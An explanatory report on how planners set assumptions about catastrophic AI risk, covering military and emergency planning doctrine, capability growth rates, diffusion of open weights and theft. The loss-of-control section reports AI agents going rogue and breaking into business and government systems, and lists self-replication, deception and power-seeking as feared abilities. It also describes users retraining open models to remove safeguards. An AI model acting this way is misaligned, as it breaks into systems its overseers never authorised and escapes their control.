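# Planning assumptions for catastrophic AI risk: continued innovation, diffusion and theft

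## What planning assumptions are and why AI risk is planned with them

A planning assumption is a statement about the future that planners treat as true so that they can continue planning, and revise when evidence contradicts it. Military staffs and emergency managers have long used planning assumptions. More recently, people in national security have begun using them to plan for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the chance that AI systems help cause deaths or damage above a stated threshold.

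Planners use assumptions for AI risk because some defences take years to build, and nobody can say reliably when AI will help cause a catastrophe, or whether it ever will. A planner who waits for a trustworthy forecast may never start. Planners instead assume that AI will keep improving, that its capabilities will spread to more people, and that somebody will steal some of the models. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) present all three ideas, though with unequal confidence.

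### Where the practice comes from

The US armed forces set out their rules for planning assumptions in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which they updated in December 2020, according to the Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*. Under that doctrine, an assumption stands in for a fact that the commander needs but does not have. Staff officers may use one only if it is logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. Because assumptions must be realistic, officers may not assume away an enemy's submarines to make the plan easier. Requiring assumptions to be essential keeps the list short, since one that changes no decision only adds another way for the plan to be wrong. The staff keep looking for the missing fact, and if it differs from what they assumed, they change the plan or switch to a branch they prepared for that case.

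American towns and counties do something similar. Many write their emergency plans with the help of *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, a manual from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. A newer edition is FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2025). Local planners in Washington State can start from the Washington Military Department's *Local CEMP Template Guide*, an outline that places "Planning Assumptions" after the summary of local hazards and before the account of how the plan will operate. FEMA tells planning teams to review their plans regularly because threats change, infrastructure ages and people move.

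Britain uses a slightly different planning tool, the reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the "worst plausible version of a risk", after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials must make these scenarios "challenging yet plausible".

When planning for river flooding, the UK government assumes a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and knocks out services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Even if a council doesn't expect such a flood, it can use the assumption to work out how many generators and temporary beds it needs, and to see that it shouldn't rely on mobile phones to reach people.

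Unlike a forecast, a planning assumption doesn't claim that something will happen, so it isn't wrong if the event never occurs. The Cabinet Office, which runs the British register, has written that its worst-case scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". Nor is an assumption a probability. The British government estimates probabilities separately, in five bands that run from under 0.2% to over 25%. It looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two years ahead for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. For a new pandemic, the planning assumption is that up to half the population falls ill, and the estimated likelihood is 5–25%. A hospital needs the first figure to work out how many beds it would take to cope, while a finance ministry needs the second to decide how much to spend on them.

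Assumptions are harder to distinguish from scenarios. A scenario is a full account of how events unfold, while an assumption is a single statement that can hold in many scenarios. The British device is a scenario from which planners derive several assumptions (two weeks, no power, no phones).

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales describes the same choice for anyone who writes about how AI could go wrong. A threat model can either assess whether certain claims about the future are plausible or assume them, in which case its conclusions hold only if the assumptions do. Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. He compares this approach to that of NASA engineers, who study the failures that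 remain plausible enough to be worth preventing and don't first prove that a mission will fail. He adds that even if his assumptions hold only for a short period, getting through that period well might still be important.

### Models, weights and who can run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

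Some companies keep a model's weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, so the company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a US Senate subcommittee that once a developer publishes a model online in full, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped". Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars at most. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he adds that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up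 about 15,000 models that other people have already "uncensored".

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model effectively has an open-weight model, and the company's filters and bans no longer apply to him.

### The routes to catastrophe that planners consider

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for US policymakers, covers AI dangers including large-scale hacking, synthetic media and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Zelikow and colleagues focus on only two kinds of threat that a government must evaluate for itself. The first is what the worst people and states could do with the most advanced models, above all in biology and cyberattack, and the second is a highly capable model escaping its developers' control.

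In biology, the worry is that a model can serve as an expert adviser. Few people have the skills to build a dangerous pathogen, and such an adviser would let more people try. How far models already do this is disputed. Alstott told the senators in September 2023 that existing models could already assist non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics. In a paper finished in February 2025, Bales wrote that the models of the time probably did not raise the risk of proliferation substantially, even though some matched experts on certain tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international consensus of experts who warn that better AI tools for tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise that misuse requires. Casper is less sure about biology and chemistry than about hacking, because researchers publish less on them and no major incident has occurred.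 He points to an attack in India in which, he says, the people involved consulted models about making compounds such as ricin.

The use of AI in cyberattacks is further along. A model looks for flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, and it can keep doing this on many targets at once. The UK government expects AI to make attacks faster and to let less skilled people carry them out. In his Harvard Gazette interview, Casper calls models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "very superhumanly good" at persistent attacks and at finding vulnerabilities. He suspects an attacker would not need much stronger models to send a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) against important infrastructure.

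Loss of control can happen without an attacker, when a model pursues something its developers did not intend and they fail to stop it. People who campaign for international "red lines" on AI want preventive safeguards against the abilities that would make this possible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking among these abilities. The subject was mostly theoretical until 2026, when, the Harvard Gazette reports, AI agents built by four American companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI) went rogue and broke into hundreds of business and government systems in Australia and the United States. Those breaches fell far short of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as an implausible route to one.

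Official planning has been slower to include loss of control. In February 2026 a British parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk, the category for slow pressures such as climate change. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out that July, and its guide still classes AI as a chronic risk. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so this classification gives a hospital or council that wants to prepare for an out-of-control AI system no scenario comparable to the two-week flood.

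Bales suggests an additional, slower route to catastrophe. He asks whether disinformation, cyberattacks, concentrated wealth and wider access to weapons could worsen one another until together they cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. Planners will find this hard to use because it has no single event to prepare for.

### How bad counts as catastrophic

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. Casper and his co-authors at the Belfer Center study AI-enabled terrorism and count an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these numbers from recent laws on frontier AI, which use them to define a "critical" incident or risk. The casualty threshold is close to the death toll of the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people.

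The threshold in an MIT survey of experts is far higher. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and could revise their views between rounds (a Delphi study). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That is 20,000 times the Belfer threshold in deaths but only 100 times in money. An event can therefore meet the MIT threshold for losses while falling far short of the one for deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than two thousand people.

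The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carry on with business as usual. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

These probabilities cover more than the chance of a million deaths. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, the experts could also count intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, used a scoring scale that describes the top level separately for ten types of harm, and told experts to go by the most severe type, so a risk could count as catastrophic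 even if nobody died.

A second panel shows how much estimates can depend on the definition of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, thresholds similar to Belfer's for deaths and MIT's for money. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 70%. If the 18 MIT risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. That is higher than the second panel's estimates, which cover a much smaller death toll over a quarter of a century. The risks surely overlap, and the intangible harms must explain part of the gap, but a percentage from one of these surveys is still of little use to a planner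 without its threshold.

Bales uses "catastrophe" to mean an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with extinction as the standard example. This is the highest threshold of any source here. At the other end of the scale, he cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, roughly an eighth of the Belfer threshold.

The choice of threshold determines what a country needs to prepare. It can handle fifty casualties with police work and spare capacity in a few hospitals, but for a pathogen that could kill a million people, it needs vaccine factories built before the outbreak starts.

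### Three assumptions in one essay

The Hoover essay was written by people from government as much as from technology: Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, who ran Google; and Jason Matheny, who worked on technology policy at the White House before leading the RAND Corporation. The essay never sets out the three assumptions as a list. Each comes up in a different part of the argument, and some are worded more firmly than others.

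They are fairly confident that innovation will continue. They write that security policy requires a basic judgment about AI as a general-purpose technology "likely to experience substantial evolution and progress in the coming years". They base this on the history of technology and on the economist Nathan Rosenberg's point that inventions tend to start out primitive and find their main uses through a long series of improvements.

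In discussing diffusion, they say governments might restrict access to model weights, and they would prefer that developers not release frontier weights without an independent evaluation first. But they conclude that such measures "can mitigate proliferation, not prevent it", and that both governments and criminal networks will probably get some of the capabilities they want. As evidence, they report that the Chinese military was already using Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

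The theft assumption has less support than the other two. The four authors say that adversaries could "in theory" steal the weights of closed models if companies fail to secure them, and that this threat needs more study. Alstott had already urged Congress in 2023 to require security procedures against theft for the largest models. A planner who assumes that adversaries will steal some weights therefore goes further than the authors do. The military tests allow this step if the assumption is realistic and the plan needs it, and a plan would be different if the company's own safeguards might suddenly stop applying.

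Zelikow and colleagues also deliberately take no position on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how dangerous it would be. By AGI they mean systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability across all or most kinds of thinking. They compare the defensive work to a base camp and AGI to the summit, and argue that governments need the camp whether or not they decide to climb. In military planning terms, a date for AGI is not an essential assumption, because their plan can go ahead without one.

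The essay also covers the possibility that its assumptions about diffusion are too optimistic. Its short closing section discusses what to do if nobody can limit the spread of dangerous capabilities at all. Governments would then need even more capacity to evaluate threats and build countermeasures, and would depend even more on private companies to supply it. Military planners would recognise this section as a branch plan, though not a detailed one.

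### Planning when prediction fails

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, made the general case for planning this way in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a paper about how poorly the Pentagon predicts the conflicts it will have to fight. He argued that planners will keep making predictions, because their jobs require it, and that those predictions will keep being wrong. He therefore wanted them to plan for being wrong as well, by shortening the time between deciding on equipment and having it, preferring equipment that adapts to many uses, and continuing to pursue competing approaches. On that view, a planning assumption is safe to use only if the plan can cope with the assumption being false.

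Chorev and Predd (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned the plans of a different US president. They argue that policymakers could see many of the underlying forces in advance but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces could take. They want leaders to prepare for AI-driven crises this decade whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology. Assuming the worst, as the title urges, goes further than the British method, in which planners must discard the extremes before they define a reasonable worst case.

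Governments still have to decide how much to spend on defences, and how soon. Evidence about a new danger usually builds up slowly, while AI changes quickly. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, and judges that speculative worst cases shape many of the feared threats. A government that acts now may burden a useful technology or build defences against something that never comes, but one that waits for proof may not get it until a disaster happens, when defences are still years from ready. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma.

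## Setting the assumption about innovation

The evidence dilemma would be milder if planners had a reliable list of things that AI cannot do. Karnofsky (2025) recalls in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that such a list was easy to write until about a decade ago, because AI systems could not match most people at naming the object in a photograph or writing down what somebody said. He finds no limits today that are stable enough to build policy on. For almost any mental task that people can do, he sees a real chance that AI will soon do it too.

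A planner who agrees will assume that AI keeps improving. This assumption is of little use without a rate of improvement, because a defence that takes three years to build may be ready early if AI improves slowly but useless if it improves quickly. The planner also needs to know where improvement comes from to judge what could slow it.

### Where improvement comes from

Developers improve models by using more computing power in training and by finding algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. After a model's release, people continue to improve it by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, writing better instructions (prompts), letting it work longer on each problem, or training it further for a particular job.

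More computing power is the easiest of these to see and count, but for several years it explained surprisingly little of the progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. They attribute such gains largely to better methods rather than larger training runs. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

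Figures from OpenAI fit this account. The company published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first phase of training. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later phases. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. A planner who expects progress to stop when one source of it stalls therefore has to explain why the other sources wouldn't sustain it this time.

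Safety tests can miss gains that come after a model's release, because a developer tests the model with the tools and prompts available at the time, and those choices affect the score. Before measuring a new model, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, choose among several scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and fix failures unrelated to ability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that much of the advance in early 2026 came from code interpreters, checking software and similar additions. If he is right, users can get much of that advance by adding such software to models already released.

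A test at release therefore shows something close to the least a model will be able to do. Someone who holds a copy of the weights can later run the model with newer tools or retrain it. He may also try harder than the testers did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) raises this last possibility. How much to allow for such gains is a matter of judgement. One cautious rule would be to assume that a model that falls just short of a dangerous ability at release will have it within a year.

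### How METR measures progress

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, 2025) introduced the most widely used measure, the time horizon. It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the average human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

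A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The agent's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, not its chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

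Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They used new, harder tasks because METR had already warned that its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

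The doubling time has been falling for years. For 2019 to 2025 as a whole, METR (2026) calculated 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The November figure equals about 110 days. A planner can get a slower or faster rate by choosing a different period, so the plan should record which period its rate comes from.

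Single measurements are also imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one model's time horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

Critics mostly object to the tasks. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real work, and adds that its testers had no prior familiarity with them, so its time estimates reflect how long a new hire would take rather than somebody who knows the project.

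Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. METR answers that the 80% horizon, though much shorter, grows at about the same speed. The objection matters less for catastrophic risk than for a business choosing a product, because a hacker whose agent fails can run it again or run a thousand copies. Reliability matters more, though, in a plot that allows only one attempt.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

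Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model at the same time. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests and extend the scale when models master the old ones. In November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

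The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks do, but a score of 174 points doesn't correspond to anything a person does, so planners can't picture it as they can a 27-hour task. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper problem that no measure of AI capability has units that, like degrees Celsius, are the same size everywhere on the scale. The step from 160 to 174 could be a larger or smaller improvement than the step from 146 to 160. Hours have the same defect, because nobody knows whether going from 100 hours to 200 is harder than going from one to two.

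Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that METR's results track Anthropic's own version of the index quite well, but suggests that both may lean heavily on coding by agents. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### From a doubling time to a range

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is 27 × 2^(*t*/*D*) hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year and grows tenfold, to about 270 hours. With METR's 2025 estimate of seven months, it reaches about 89 hours after a year.

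*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to a different benchmark, gives a rate between the two. It estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 5.8, for models released between June 2023 and February 2026.

| Assumption | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | Months to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 9 |
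| Central | 4.8 months | 150 hours | 860 hours | 12 |
| METR's 2025 estimate | 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours | 18 |
| Stall | none | 27 hours | 27 hours | never |

After one year, projections at the fast and central rates differ by less than a factor of two, which is well within the error of a single measurement. After two years, they differ by a factor of three. The choice of rate therefore matters little for next year's budget, but planners should revisit it before committing money to anything that will take longer.

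The central rate is a doubling time of 4.8 months. This figure averages over almost three years, including slow stretches, so it is less likely to reflect a temporary burst than the 3.6-month figure. The case for using 3.6 months is that it is the most recent measurement. If METR's next few measurements stay near it, the argument for 4.8 months fails and the central rate should be faster. The rate should also change, to a slower one, if doubling times settle above six months.

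The planner writes the main schedule for the central rate, then uses the fast rate to find defences that would arrive too late. These need either an earlier start or a stopgap. The planner uses the stall to find defences worth buying even if innovation stops, because existing models already justify them. Even in a stall, people will go on improving the tools around today's models. A planner who allows one doubling for that would prepare for 54 hours instead of 27.

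Flat scores alone aren't enough to conclude that a stall has begun, because scores also flatten once models have mastered a test. Ten months without improvement on tasks that the best models still mostly fail would be better evidence, since the central rate implies about two doublings in that time.

Simple projections of this kind have done reasonably well so far. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) extended METR's trend and suggested that agents might complete a full working week of software engineering by early 2027. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon reaches 40 hours, or one working week, in January 2027 at the fast rate and in March at the seven-month rate. METR has changed its tasks since the paper was written, so the projection and the current figures match less closely than they appear to.

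The table cannot show at how many hours a model becomes dangerous, so the 160-hour line above is a convention that lets planners compare dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had the same difficulty predicting when AI could replace a company's programmers. They could not say which time horizon that corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A planner concerned with pathogens knows even less, because METR's tasks contain hardly any biology.

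### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

All these projections assume fairly smooth progress. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not take large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The assumption doesn't limit how fast AI capabilities can improve. If automated researchers multiplied the research effort tenfold in a month, capabilities could rise sharply within that month without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues word it this way because they also find it plausible that AI will accelerate its own development.

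Their safety plan depends on this assumption in two ways. They can test safeguards on today's models and expect to notice flaws as models improve. They can also prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave anything far more powerful for later.

In support, they point out that AI progress has not looked discontinuous so far. Greenblatt's review of 2025 is a useful test because developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He found somewhat faster progress but no very large jump. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to break METR's chart in spring 2026, Marcus noted that it was not far off the trend on the Epoch index.

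All of this concerns general capability, but planners worry about particular skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score on OpenAI's smooth pretraining measure. A model could improve steadily on average and still suddenly acquire the last skill needed for some attack.

Governments also see less of AI progress than developers do. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has three internal models better than any the public has seen. Progress that looks gradual inside the company can look like a jump to everyone else.

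A real jump in ability would most undermine plans that rely on warning. Tests of the previous model would have given no hint of the new ability, and safeguards that worked on that model might fail on the new one. The planner would have only the defences that already existed. A model far above the trend would be evidence of such a jump if its developer could not trace the difference to more computing power or research effort. Outsiders can check this only if developers publish figures on both.

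### The case for a slower rate

Larger training runs need more chips and electricity, and manufacturers and power companies take years to add capacity. The supply of good human-written text also grows slowly. Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress take such limits seriously. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.

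Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so developers could increase that amount many times without a much larger budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, its use of computing power can grow only as fast as the budget does.

The stronger evidence for assuming slower innovation comes from tasks that can't be graded automatically. METR's November update included some of these tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

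Results from real work inside AI companies are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that people often have to correct work that looked finished.

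These figures imply a 50% horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own tasks, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from similar data that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and by a growing margin. The two horizons probably differ partly because OpenAI counts the hours of employees who know the code, and they need less time than the newcomers METR counts.

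OpenAI's data are less reassuring about how fast agents are improving than about how capable they are. Agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth if he requires 80% success. A planner who accepts the 50% figures has good reason to shift the central curve later, but weaker reason to assume slower growth. A ninefold gap is a little over three doublings, or about 15 months at the central rate.

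This case would no longer hold if METR's staff began using evaluations designed by AI, or if AI came to succeed as often on OpenAI's longer, messier tasks as on METR's. The separate argument from chips and energy would fail if growth in computing power slowed but the doubling time did not lengthen.

### The case for a faster rate

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. If the models speed up that work, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The horizon's doubling time would then keep shrinking.

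The best evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic, which let four METR researchers examine internal data for 11 weeks. Their November 2026 report, as Rodriguez summarises it, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on abilities that are easy to measure. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

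Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the public version, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material could have helped competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR's independence because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic says that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

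The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts on 10 November mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (80% of a doubling, as an exponent, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this at under 4%.

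All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, by which they mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the forecasters want companies and governments to slow it.

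They used several methods. A straight-line projection of research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) gives the second half of 2027, even if AI causes no further acceleration. A projection based on how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Most of these calculations draw on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

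The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts are another reason not to plan on a single date. By December 2025 the group had moved its forecasts later, and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quoted its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as expecting the key milestones around 2030. By spring he had moved his date for AI that can replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but a vaccine factory takes longer to build than these forecasts have lasted.

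A planner can represent the loop without adopting anyone's date by assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon reaches about 390 hours after one year, compared with 270 at the constant fast rate. After two years it passes 37,000 hours, about 18 years of full-time work, compared with 2,700. The formula breaks down soon afterwards because it implies infinitely many doublings within 36 months. It is still useful for showing that the first year would reveal little about whether doublings are speeding up, since the difference between 270 and 390 hours would be lost in measurement error.

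Planners therefore need to watch the pace of research inside the companies as well as the horizon. If METR or another evaluator repeats the Anthropic study in mid-2027 and finds that the speed-up is still near two even though the company's models do far more of the work, then something is blocking the loop and the constant rates are good enough. A speed-up of three or four would mean the 3.6-month row is too slow for the fast case.

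## Setting the assumption about diffusion

The weights of the models with a 27-hour horizon are private, so their developers can refuse a criminal's requests or ban him. Planners therefore need a second assumption, about how long diffusion takes. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to people whom its first developer would not knowingly serve. A hostile actor's access lag is the time between the first developer getting a capability and that actor getting it.

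Defenders can use the lag to prepare. If a gang will have a given hacking ability in six months, a hospital has six months to repair the flaws that ability would expose. The lag may be close to zero for a government with its own AI industry and more than a year for a teenager with a gaming computer, so a single figure for everyone would be misleading.

### How capabilities spread lawfully

Capabilities can spread legally, and the most direct route is the release of open weights. Almost all the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that the Japanese site @IT summarises in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The best known are Z.ai's GLM models, Moonshot AI's Kimi models and DeepSeek's models. Many companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. Nvidia, for example, hopes to sell more chips, and Alibaba hopes to draw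 customers to its cloud.

Those reasons can change. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, describes Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier, but Meta has since turned to closed models. RedMonk finds that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

A second developer can also build the same capability itself. It needs many chips and skilled staff, but it doesn't need a copy of the first model, and it already knows that the capability is possible. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in April 2026 two closed models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. When a competitor is that close, one company's caution does little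 to delay the capability's spread. Replication isn't always independent, however. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi thinks that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude.

Falling costs then bring the capability to people with less money. Text as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. A later edition of the report behind those figures, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), gives a fall of about 60-fold in 45 months. By either estimate, the price has halved every six to eight months. The decline isn't guaranteed to continue. DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026.

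AI can already do serious attack work cheaply. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. If the price of that ability falls as fast as the price of GPT-4's abilities did, the same work will cost about $300 after one year.

### Why nobody can undo an open release

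A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can switch the model off, but if the weights are public, other people will still have copies on machines the company cannot monitor. According to AISI, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, decide who has access, and withdraw the model.

Filters and monitoring are separate programs on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. This training adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI finds that people with the weights can often reverse the training easily.

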